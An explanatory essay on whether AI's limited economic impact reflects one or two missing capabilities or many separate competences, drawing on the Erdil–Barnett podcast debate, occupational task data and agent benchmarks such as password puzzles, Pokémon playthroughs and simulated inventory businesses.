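# Whether AI progress depends on a few decisive capabilities or many distinct competences, and what follows for its economic impact

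## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, solve hard mathematical problems and hold fluent conversations. Many people once expected abilities like these to transform the economy, yet the measured effect on economic output is still small. Forecasters explain the gap in two main ways. On the few-capabilities view, humans keep one or two advantages over AI, and most of AI's potential economic effect depends on its matching humans in those areas. On the many-competences view, intelligence consists of many separate abilities, large economic effects require most of them, and AI has acquired only some.

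The question in this form goes back to a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett on the podcast of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The episode, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, came out on 28 March 2025. Barnett placed them near opposite ends of opinion inside Epoch, with Erdil expecting slow change and himself expecting change that was fairly fast by Epoch's standards. Some heads of AI companies expected far more, far sooner. Both men then moved to Mechanize, as Fortune reported. The company builds simulated work settings for training AI models and sells them to AI labs, so each man now has a commercial interest in the answer.

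In a conversation with Erdil, Barnett began by observing that AI had mastered one domain after another: game-playing in the late 2010s, language processing in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning, which it was still mastering at the time. If there are only a limited number of such domains, AI will be able to do everything once it has mastered them all. If three or four remain, that would take perhaps 10 to 15 years at the past pace. The remaining domains might include robotics, the combined handling of text, images and sound, and agency, which means carrying out a plan in a changing setting and correcting it when things go wrong.

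Erdil doubted that the pace could hold, since developers cannot keep multiplying their training computation as fast as they have. His larger doubt was about N. He granted that one could have a model in which almost all of AI's economic effect is "downstream of one or two capabilities that humans have over AIs", but he did not find it very plausible. AI could already do many different things, yet their combined economic effect was relatively small, so he thought one should assume by default that more is missing. He added that people seem to find more separate competences in intelligence the closer they look, and tend to notice a competence only once its absence holds AI back. His example was a kind of common-sense question that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to pose, about what happens to one object when somebody moves another. Models got better at such questions, but no transformation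 followed. Erdil said that anyone who had announced in 2010 that only one or two things were left would have been wrong.

Barnett replied that the same facts fit his own picture. Perhaps AI has had little effect because the economy needs all the pieces together, in which case the effect will come late and fairly suddenly, and nobody can infer its eventual size from what has happened so far. Erdil agreed that one cannot simply extrapolate. He had argued much the same three weeks earlier in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025), where he expected most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks that AI could not yet perform at all. This concession weakens his case more than it seemed to in the conversation, because the small effect so far was one of his reasons for thinking N is large. If a small effect is also what one would see just before the last piece arrives, it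 is much weaker evidence for a large N. His remaining reason is his impression that intelligence keeps turning out to have more parts than people thought.

### Capabilities, competences and growth

Both men use "capability" and "competence" interchangeably, as most people in the debate do, but it helps to distinguish them. A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as proving theorems or booking travel. A competence is a component of intelligence that a system can have or lack independently of the others. A capability may draw on several competences, each of which may also support many other capabilities.

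The disputed word is "independently". Barnett suggested that most of the value was being held back by a lack of long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep track of goals and facts over hours, days or weeks of work. Few jobs consist of one-off tasks that need no background, so a system that forgets the outline of a conversation after a few hours is of limited use. Erdil agreed that coherence mattered but denied that it was the same thing as agency. He pointed out that models also did foolish things in short tasks, where there was hardly anything to forget. If he is right, a developer could fix the forgetting and still have a system that handles a change of plan badly.

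In this debate, transformative impact means economic growth far above the modern norm, and the two men used two thresholds for it. The lower is growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, in the United States or perhaps the world. The higher is 30% a year. The US economy grows by about 2% to 2.5% a year. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in about 35 years; at 5% it takes 14 years, and at 30% less than three.

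Erdil's median date for passing the 5% threshold was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. For 30%, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, because even given an AI system as good as humans at everything, he was only 70% to 80% sure that 30% growth would follow. A date for transformative impact therefore combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how that will affect the economy.

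The thresholds exclude much that most people would call transformative. Both men said they had in mind something much larger than the internet. Erdil thought that long-horizon coherence alone could easily bring in trillions of dollars of revenue a year, but both agreed that this would still fall short of explosive growth. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so a few trillion more would be the largest commercial success in history but only a one-time rise in output of a few per cent. Someone who says that a single missing capability holds back "most of the value" may therefore be right about trillions in revenue but wrong about reaching the 30% threshold.

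Another common measure, used almost as often, is the date when AI could do every job that people could in principle do remotely. It measures what AI can do, not growth. Forecasts of this date are uncertain, and even one person's can change within a month. Erdil said about 30 years on the podcast, and a month later *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20.

### Booking a flight and being a travel agent

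A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as booking a seat on a plane. A job is the set of tasks that an employer gives to one person, along with responsibility for the overall result. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models how firms divide work between people and machines, describes an occupation as a combination of jobs with different mixes of tasks.

The standard example comes from another 2025 podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*, in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a colleague from Epoch AI and later Mechanize. Erdil remarked that AI systems could not yet book a flight properly, and Patel asked how much it would change his mind if they could by the end of 2026. Erdil said it would change little, since he expected them to manage it by the end of 2025. He argued that nobody's job consists of booking flights, and that people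 describe a worker's job as doing X when X takes up only a small fraction of the day. Even travel agents spend most of their time on other things, so automating bookings would not automate their jobs.

Patel objected that some people earn their living by booking flights, and Besiroglu seemed ready to concede the point for a job that consists only of that. O*NET OnLine's *Travel Agents*, a page in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, partly supports Erdil on ordinary travel agents. It lists eight tasks, one of which is booking transport and hotels. Travel agents also find out where customers want to go and what they can spend, work out prices, sell package tours, take payment, keep records, obtain tickets and hand out brochures.

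Someone more bullish than Erdil could read the same list and ask which of these tasks is supposed to be hard for a machine. Patel made a version of this point, saying that the other things people do on a computer are just made up of things like booking a flight. Erdil answered that these things are not disconnected. He argued that everything a person does consists of moving parts of the body, and that each movement is simple but putting them together is difficult. The O*NET page offers some support for his view. Its general description of the occupation says that agents may help resolve clients' travel problems, but none of the eight tasks covers that. For example, helping a client who is due at a wedding and whose connection is cancelled at midnight does not break down neatly into tasks like making bookings and providing brochures.

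Firms can redraw jobs, which complicates matters further. In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm with a sequence of tasks decides where one worker's job ends and the next one's begins. A broad job needs a worker with every skill involved, and the firm pays for all of those skills even while the worker is using only one. Narrow jobs avoid that waste but need hand-offs between workers, which take time. With n tasks in a fixed order, the firm can choose whether to draw a boundary at each of n − 1 points, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of jobs. That is 4 for three tasks, and it would be 128 for a travel agent's eight tasks if they ran in a fixed order.

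When AI takes over a task and a person only checks the result, the task requires less skill and perhaps less time. Both changes can alter the cheapest way to divide tasks into jobs, so a travel agency that automates bookings may merge two jobs or split one, rather than keep the same jobs with one task removed. A task's place in the sequence also matters. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of attempts to measure which occupations AI could affect, warns that scores which treat tasks as independent will misjudge which jobs are at risk, because AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps. These changes happen only after a firm decides to use the technology, which *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* treats as a separate stage from the technology's being able to do the work.

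The United States had 65,700 travel agents in 2024, decades after websites let customers book for themselves, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects little or no change in their number from 2025 to 2035. (How many there would be without the websites is another matter.)

Erdil and Barnett agree on this. Two months after the podcast, they wrote an essay with Besiroglu on the same distinction, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They point out that compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for the machine, already produce nearly all machine code, yet software engineers still have jobs. They expect AI to write most code fairly soon, but they expect the profession to be among the last white-collar occupations to disappear completely, because replacing engineers entirely requires a system that can handle nearly everything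 a person does at a computer. The remaining dispute is over how many competences such a system needs. Erdil told Patel that people who expect fast change think of jobs as simpler than they are, and that this is an important difference between their view and his.

The dispute was still continuing in the summer of 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans in all areas.

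### Three different counts

People in this debate use "How many big things are left?" to ask at least three different questions, often within a few minutes of each other.

The dispute can be about how many components intelligence has. Erdil was addressing this question when he said that intelligence, on closer inspection, seems to contain "tons of different competences".

It can also refer to how many of those components the economy needs before output rises sharply. That number could be much smaller. In 2025 Erdil emphasized that no model had come up with an interesting new definition in mathematics. That may bear on how intelligent the models were, but a system could lack that ability and still run a warehouse.

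The question can also be how many research advances it takes to build the missing components. Erdil, trying to say where he and Barnett differed, wondered "how many big things are there that are supposed to be discovered". Barnett's N domains mostly fit this meaning too. He describes them as areas of ability, but he extrapolates the rate at which research has been solving them.

These numbers can differ, as an example from Erdil shows. He considered what would happen if someone from the future supplied a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) of records of models making plans and carrying them out. He thought it more than 80% likely that this could be enough to give existing models the agency they lacked, but nobody had the data or a clear way to generate it. Such records would presumably teach a model many things at once, such as noticing that a plan has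 failed or knowing when to stop and ask. If intelligence has forty components, the economy needs fifteen of them, AI lacks ten of those fifteen, and one new kind of training supplies all ten, then Erdil is right that intelligence has many components, even though researchers have only one thing left to work out, as someone on the other side might say.

(It could go the other way. One stubborn competence might take five separate inventions.)

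The joint essay by Erdil and colleagues leans towards the more optimistic case. It attributes the narrowness of AI agents to their training data, and argues that more general abilities should emerge if developers train models by trial and error in rich and varied enough settings, much as they did when developers trained models on huge amounts of text. This is compatible with intelligence having a great many parts, because AI might already have most of them, say thirty-eight out of forty. The few-capabilities view is a claim about what is still missing and what it is worth to the economy, so a long list of the parts of intelligence refutes it only if AI lacks many of them and the economy needs the missing ones.

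The two views lead to very different forecasts. If one or two missing capabilities hold back most of the economic effect, growth could stay ordinary until shortly before it jumps, and the date depends on when researchers solve a particular problem. If the economy needs many more competences and they arrive one by one, the jump is decades away, unless a single advance delivers many of them together.

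## What counts as one capability

How many capabilities AI lacks depends on what counts as one capability. Agency could count as one, or it could be divided into separate capabilities, such as noticing that a plan has failed and choosing a better one. People in the debate use at least four tests to decide such cases, usually without saying which, and the tests often give different results.

### Four tests

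Under the separation test, two abilities are distinct if a system can have either one without the other. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on whether general intelligence is a single method or a collection of narrow ones, gives an example from brain damage. Adults with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart but still tell objects apart, while people with a much rarer condition can tell faces apart but not objects. The test requires both cases because if people only ever lost the ability to tell faces apart, faces might just be harder to distinguish than other objects.

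Under the correlation test, two abilities count as one capability if systems that are better at one are usually better at the other. This is easy to measure given enough systems and scores, usually with factor analysis. But a correlation doesn't explain why the two abilities improve together. They may rely on some of the same mechanisms, or AI companies may just be working on both at once.

Under the transfer test, two abilities count as one capability if training one improves the other. The essay uses this test to distinguish one capability from many. If a single method underlies intelligence, a system that gets better at prediction in one field also gets better in the others. Otherwise, the system has to learn each field separately, which makes progress much slower.

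Under the job test, two abilities count separately if lacking either one would stop a system from doing some job, even if it had the other. The test depends on what the work requires, not on the system, so an ability that no employer needs does not count.

Recognising faces and recognising objects can count as one capability or two, depending on the test. They are two under the separation test. But the essay also mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that one general learning process may build many specialised parts. If so, an engineer who could copy that process would not have to build each part separately.

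### The password puzzles

Barnett thought that a lack of long-horizon coherence held back most of AI's value. In a podcast conversation with Barnett, Erdil argued that agency is different from long-horizon coherence, citing as evidence two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who collects examples of what language models cannot do. Fraser gave models a simple command-line environment where they could list and read files.

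In one puzzle, a directory holds numbered files, say 1 to 16. One contains a password and the rest are empty. The model has about $10, pays $1 for each command, and should find the password with as much money left as possible. Under the puzzle's rules, if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The model should open file 16 first, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too, and there would be no password. Even reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, opened files at random until they happened to open file 16.

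In the other puzzle, the password is in one of ten files, chosen at random. Finding it pays $3, and opening each file costs $1. The right move is not to play, but the models usually started opening files anyway. Searching until the password turns up takes 5.5 files on average, for an average loss of $2.50. Giving up after any set number of files also loses money on average. Opening just one, for example, gives a one-in-ten chance of $3, for an average loss of 70 cents.

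Neither puzzle requires the model to keep track of much, so poor coherence cannot explain the failures. This meets half of the separation test. The other half would require a system that acts sensibly at every step but loses track of its task over a week. It is also unclear whether the models lacked agency. Erdil allowed that a model might get the answer if someone presented the problem as a puzzle. If so, the model can do the reasoning but lacks the habit of noticing when a situation calls for it.

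An experiment in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, February 2026) supports this reading. It used a game much like the second puzzle. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the player can either commit to a box or check one first, which multiplies the eventual prize by a known fraction. The best policy is to commit once some box's probability of holding the prize exceeds that fraction, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed this policy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the odds and the model could reason before acting. It followed the policy in 20% of games with reasoning switched off and in 23% without the odds, though nobody could play perfectly without them.

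Ding and colleagues also tried a coding task in which the model could have learned the odds of each file format from clues in the file names. After training by trial and error, it still ran a test before its first attempt every time, whether the penalty for testing was small or large. So even a small model can calculate whether a test is worthwhile when somebody sets up the calculation, but it does not reliably set it up on its own.

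Much larger models have a similar weakness. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) let models pay for evidence before deciding whether to deploy something. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they sought it by at most 21 percentage points, even though their written reasons were full of expected-value arguments. Models also act when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks that check whether an agent both acts when it should and refrains when it should. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were 21 points better at acting than at refraining.

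Erdil was probably right that agency is more than coherence. But agency itself also seems to involve several distinct competences, such as calculating whether to play, realising that one ought to calculate, and being prepared to do nothing. It seems almost as easy to have one of these without the others as to have coherence without agency.

### Knowing the way out of Mt. Moon

In early 2025 an Anthropic employee began livestreaming the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that on one attempt Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. Yet Claude had seen so many walkthroughs in training that, as Erdil pointed out, a person stuck there could have asked it for directions.

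Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gives an early measurement of it. The model Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It first calculated a score for each option, with higher scores for options that had paid well and for those it had rarely tried. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it still tended to pick the option that had paid best so far instead of the one with the highest score.

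Mt. Moon is a less clear-cut example than it seems, because following directions takes more than knowing them. On a later attempt, Claude wrongly concluded that it had finished the cave and deleted its notes on the route. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, a set of research notes from 2025, attributes the trouble to the models' vision of the game, which it describes as really bad. Viewers argued about whether the problem was memory, vision or executive function (setting goals, ranking them and sticking to them), and one suspected that Claude's executive function was fine.

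Later models got stuck in other places. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks in an office building because it ignored items on the floor, including the key card it needed. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave fairly quickly but stayed there for months because it could not find the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. The post attributes the progress to small gains in vision, note-taking and giving up on things that were not working, rather than to any great leap.

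Even the errors with switches are hard to classify. One commenter who had watched the stream argued that Opus 4.6 could see the tile clearly and sometimes identified it as a possible switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. If so, what looked like a vision error was actually a reasoning error.

The developer also changed the software around the model between runs, adding a zoom tool and saved screenshots while removing some earlier help, so Opus 4.7's win was not due to the model alone. Soon afterwards, Claude Fable 5 finished a related game, Pokémon FireRed, from raw screenshots with no maps or navigation aids. Its win is much harder to attribute to outside help, though it may have relied on memorised walkthroughs.

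Simulated businesses are a better test, since there is no walkthrough to remember. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems came and went, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Each week the model placed an order and wrote down what it thought was happening. The score compares the model's total cost with two benchmarks:

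score = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

The simple rule tops up stock to a fixed level regardless of any signs of trouble. The reference policy applies exact probability calculations to the same weekly reports the model receives. Scores run from 0, for a model that does no better than the simple rule, to 1, for one that matches the reference policy. In one run the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gave Sonnet a score of 0.26.

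Each of the four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. But their average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models with negative scores named problems slightly faster. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port, then counted the 104 units stuck behind it as incoming stock and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure, taking emergency measures that cost far more than the closure would have.

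With only four models and one run per scenario, the exact ranking means little, but the models differed much more in their results than in their diagnoses. It is less clear that this is a gap between knowing and doing. A manager who can tell that the port is congested may still lack other knowledge, such as how many units to order. The reference policy had an advantage here because it used the true probabilities of each kind of trouble, while the models had only a description in words.

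*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (November 2026), which included the newest models, avoids part of this objection by comparing models with their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model running a simulated produce business wrote down a sales forecast, it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. A fixed buying rule earned $6,412 a quarter. Only three of the 16 models beat it, and not by much: GPT-6 Astra earned $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275. The weakest, GPT-6 Luna, lost $8,667.

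There is some evidence that a model can act better while its knowledge of its situation gets worse. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. They estimated from its internal activity where it "believed" it was and which positions it preferred, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best move given those beliefs. When the model reasoned before acting, the average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but its position also became harder to read from its internal activity, with accuracy falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. As far as such readings can be trusted, the model's actions did not improve because it had a more accurate representation of the grid.

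The job test gives a different result for much of this, because a gap between knowing and doing matters economically only where nobody can write the rule down. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that a model which can describe an algorithm but not carry it out can write it as a program and have a computer run it. Where the model may run code, this gap doesn't stop it from doing the job. In the produce business, an even simpler remedy is to let the fixed rule do the buying, which would have earned more for the owners of 13 of the 16 models.

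### Programming contests and programming jobs

By early 2025, models were among the best competitive programmers in the world. Five years earlier, as Erdil and Barnett noted, they had been worse than almost any human programmer. Contest problems come with a complete statement and an automatic way to check the answer, whereas an engineer at a company gets a bug report that may be wrong.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents by asking them to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more than raising the reasoning effort. The paper concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable.

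Larger pieces of work pose a further difficulty because their flaws can take longer to find. In a March note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher reported having Claude Opus 4.6 build text versions of two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. The results were mostly playable but somewhat broken. In July the researcher went back to Slay the Spire and found further problems that only long play or an experienced player would reveal. The researcher wrote that models' work often looks good at first but worse on closer examination, whereas a first look at a person's work usually reveals more. Stronger models have come out since, so this describes the models of spring 2026 better than those available at the end of the year.

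Under the separation test, contest programming and ordinary engineering are different abilities, or at least a system can have the first without much of the second. The correlation test would put them closer together, because both have improved greatly over the longer run. The job test splits engineering itself into separate abilities. An agent that edits working code because of a mistaken report is a nuisance, but adding a sentence to the prompt partly fixes this. Faults that only a careful expert can find are worse, because the employer must pay for a thorough check that could take nearly as long as the work itself.

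### From one item to dozens

*GroundAct* (2025), a benchmark of text-based environments, divides acting in a simple world into seven kinds of task, from following a direct command to recognising unprompted that a job needs two agents. Across 15 models, skill at reasoning about the properties of objects correlated only weakly with skill at using tools or coordinating. Training a small model on examples raised its success on direct commands from 0.6% to 76.3%, but on the unprompted cooperation tasks only from 1.5% to 5.5%. By both the correlation test and the transfer test, much of what people call agency is also several abilities, at least in a model that small.

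O*NET, the occupational database that lists the travel agent's eight tasks, also lists dozens of abilities, skills and areas of knowledge. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) explain that abilities are lasting traits, skills are capacities that people develop, and knowledge is organised facts and principles. For every occupation, O*NET rates each item's importance from 1 to 5 and the level required from 0 to 7. The three researchers matched 383 AI benchmarks to these items by comparing their descriptions, which gives a long and quite specific account of where AI is improving.

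The list exists to describe how jobs differ for human workers, so it can leave out abilities that matter for AI. Almost any adult who has checked an empty room three times will try another one, so the list has little reason to include that ability, but it made a difference of days for a model in Mt. Moon.

No level of detail is right for every purpose. The separation test can keep adding competences, because it can count two puzzles as separate competences whenever some model passes one and fails the other. Erdil partly conceded this problem when he said that models keep solving the puzzles that used to defeat them, but people then find new ones that are no harder for a human. The correlation test can count too few competences, because nearly everything can look like one ability when nearly every score is rising. The transfer test marks real boundaries and is the one that matters to a researcher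 deciding what to train next, but those boundaries depend on the model's size and training method.

The job test matters most for economic purposes because it is the only one that gives a reason to stop splitting capabilities. If splitting one in two makes no difference to which jobs AI can do, or at what cost, an economist can leave it whole. The test can give a cost rather than a yes or no. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes a viewer of the Pokémon stream who guessed in 2025 that a brief word of advice from a person every hour would have got Claude ten times further, and suggested that one employee could supervise ten such systems. If that were right, bad planning would add a tenth of a salary to the cost of each system rather than keep AI out of the job. A missing competence has a large economic effect when supplying it some other way costs nearly as much as employing a person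 to do the whole job.

The test has its own weaknesses. One is that a job's requirements change while AI improves. Cantarella and colleagues found that between 2011 and 2025 the US occupations most exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of capabilities, but more proficiency in the most exposed ones. Another is that obstacles tend to appear one at a time. Nobody watching Claude go in circles in Mt. Moon could have known that a key card and some floor switches would each delay its successors for weeks or months. A list of missing competences drawn up in 2025 would probably have included only "executive function".

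A forecaster also can't tell from the job test alone when the missing items will arrive. They need the transfer test as well, to find out which items come together from the same training.

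## The argument that a few capabilities decide most of the economic effect

In his *Alignment Newsletter* in early 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that humans learn so many tasks so quickly because of only a few underlying factors, such as "the ability to process culture", and that almost every task requires near-human levels of them. If so, AI should suddenly start to beat people at many tasks once it reaches roughly human level in those factors.

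The jump can happen even if the underlying capability improves steadily. Suppose every task requires between 90% and 100% of the human level on a single factor, and AI starts at 50% and gains five points a year. For eight years AI can do none of the tasks, and over the next two it becomes able to do all of them. Shah disliked counting tasks because the count stays near zero until AI is close to human level.

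As an argument about the economy, it runs like this:

1. Humans do a great many jobs by means of a few underlying faculties.
2. Almost every job needs those faculties at near-human level.
3. AI still lacks one or two of them and already has the rest.
4. Supplying the missing ones would therefore open most jobs to AI at once.

Shah's statement does not include the third step. If he is right, AI could still fall short on every factor while improving on all of them together. People who say that only one or two things are left add a claim about how far AI has already come. "Most jobs" also needs qualifying, because many jobs require a body. When Patel told Erdil that the models were almost there, Erdil replied that he could not ask Claude to pick up a cup.

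### The short path from apes to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used evolution to argue that human versatility has few sources. He made the case in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who disputed it, and later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, roughly a quarter of a million generations. The human brain has since grown to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but it has the same main parts. Natural selection builds complicated machinery slowly, because each new part has to spread through a population before selection can reliably build on it. It did not have time to build a separate mechanism for each thing that humans can do and chimpanzees cannot. Yet the difference in ability is far larger than the difference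 in brain size, since chimpanzees do no engineering at all. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small set of changes must have opened up a huge range of abilities.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky's co-written 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related argument that does not depend on dates. It argues that no distant ancestor built a skyscraper or a moon rocket, so natural selection cannot have put those skills in human genes, and people must get them from a general ability to learn. The page compares a newcomer to a town who memorises the routes she needs with one who studies a map. The second is slower on familiar trips but can drive anywhere, and what she has learned would even help her design streets for another town. The page also concedes that nobody has a mature theory of generality. It makes a good case that human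 learning is general, but it leaves open how many parts that learning has.

The ape argument has a gap when applied to AI, because it concerns the difference between apes and humans, and AI developers do not start with an ape. A chimpanzee can already see, climb, pursue a goal for an afternoon and, to some degree, notice when an approach is not working, abilities that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. If the abilities AI lacks are ones that apes have, the short path from apes to humans is no guide to how many there are. Erdil leans towards this view. In his conversation with Barnett, he argued that a skill which varies little from person to person is probably one that evolution has refined for a long time, and therefore hard for AI to match. Models have become very good at mathematics, which humans developed recently, but were slow to learn to cross a cave in a children's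 game.

### What one training method has produced

Progress in AI offers a second kind of support. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, used a much more general method. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that a variant of it later broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games.

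Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, described the same history in a 2026 talk at Stanford (McDowell 2026). As a student he was more impressed by Kasparov's brain than by Deep Blue, because Kasparov could also speak five languages and drive a car. His company's first big result was a system that learned Atari games from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it could not win a point at Pong, but soon after winning its first, it was winning whole games. After the Go match, his team applied the same ideas to predicting how proteins fold. Go and protein folding both involve too many possibilities to check them all, so a program has to learn which ones are worth examining.

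Language models have gone further, because developers no longer need a new system for each subject. They train a model to predict text, then improve it with human feedback and trial and error, and that one model can translate, write software and prove theorems. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel described giving a coding model a vague request and getting a working application ten minutes later. He wrote that the best explanation was that the model is "powered by baby general intelligence".

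This evidence better supports the claim that progress depends on a few research advances than the claim that it depends on a few faculties. DeepMind reused a method across games, but it had to train on each game separately, and Hassabis calls its protein program a specialised hybrid. A language model does have many abilities in one system, but its training text covered nearly every subject, so its breadth may come from that text rather than from a general faculty.

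### More knowledge than any person, and less pay

A person who knew as much law, medicine and programming as a leading model would be extremely well paid. Yet Erdil expected OpenAI to take in only about $12 billion in 2025, enough to pay $100,000 each to 120,000 people, or fewer than one in a thousand American workers. Revenue understates how much people use the models, since many are free, and Erdil noted that OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year. But it was still very small compared with what people with that much knowledge would earn.

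On the few-capabilities view, scarce knowledge earns high pay only in combination with ordinary abilities. Employers pay lawyers well because few people know the law, but lawyers also need abilities so ordinary that no job advertisement mentions them. In the same conversation, Barnett said that people judge AI by abilities that few humans have, such as proving theorems, when the ones that matter most to the economy are those nearly everyone has. A system that has the knowledge without the ordinary abilities will, on this view, have little economic value, and if a developer supplies them, all the knowledge becomes valuable at the same time.

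This explains why the effect could be small now and large later, but it does not show that the ordinary abilities AI lacks are few. Almost every adult can notice a mistake, ask for help, remember yesterday's meeting and recognize an urgent request, so the wage data would look the same whether AI lacked one such ability or thirty.

If the ability to process culture is decisive, as in Shah's example, language models might seem to have it already, because they have taken in more written culture than any human could. One possible answer to the puzzle is that people keep absorbing culture every day, much of it from colleagues who never write it down, whereas a model stops when its training ends. This is close to what Patel suggests models are missing.

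### Continual learning

Patel based his case on his own attempts to use AI. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays for his podcast. These were short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model perfectly. He rated the models five out of ten and complained mainly that they did not get better with practice.

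Patel compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough. A model does improve within a session, and after Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs, it would start to suggest good ones. But it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries helped only a little. One coding tool summarized its history but left out the reason for an improvement, and the model then undid the improvement.

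Patel was arguing against Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Bricken had said that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate that work within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. They disagree about whether prior training can replace learning on the job. If it can, AI companies can automate most office work without continual learning, but they need a very large number of datasets, which looks more like the many-competences view.

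Continual learning has an advantage over every other candidate because it could supply other competences. A system that learns at work could acquire whatever competences the job turns out to require. As Patel pointed out, its copies could also pool what they learn, so a single model would in effect be learning every job at once. A few capabilities could then decide most of the economic effect even if intelligence had hundreds of parts.

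However, learning from experience requires other competences, including noticing that something went wrong and forming a reasonable idea of why. If Claude Opus 4.6 treated the floor switches in its Pokémon cave as decoration every time, more practice would not have helped. Continual learning may therefore be worth little until a model is good at judging its own failures.

Patel's forecast became less dramatic within a few months. In June he wrote that solving the problem would bring a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models, though he expected broken early versions first, and he put even odds on human-level learning in any white-collar job by 2032. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He compared this to learning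 a task from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He no longer expected runaway gains for whichever lab first made progress. Someone can therefore believe that one capability matters more than any other and still expect it to arrive gradually.

Some companies build practice settings in which models rehearse using a web browser or a spreadsheet. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they will not, AGI is not imminent. An intermediate outcome is possible. Office workers across the economy use much of the same software, so rehearsal could enable AI to do much of their work without being able to learn as a new employee does.

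### Coherence, unhobbling and generalisation

Barnett's candidate was long-horizon coherence, which he thought would create a great deal of value even if models got no better at handling images or controlling robots. He was hesitant because people had been predicting for some time that models would soon stop losing track during long tasks, and those predictions had kept falling a little short. The evidence has moved in his favour, at least for software, where the length of task that models could finish was already doubling every seven months in 2025.

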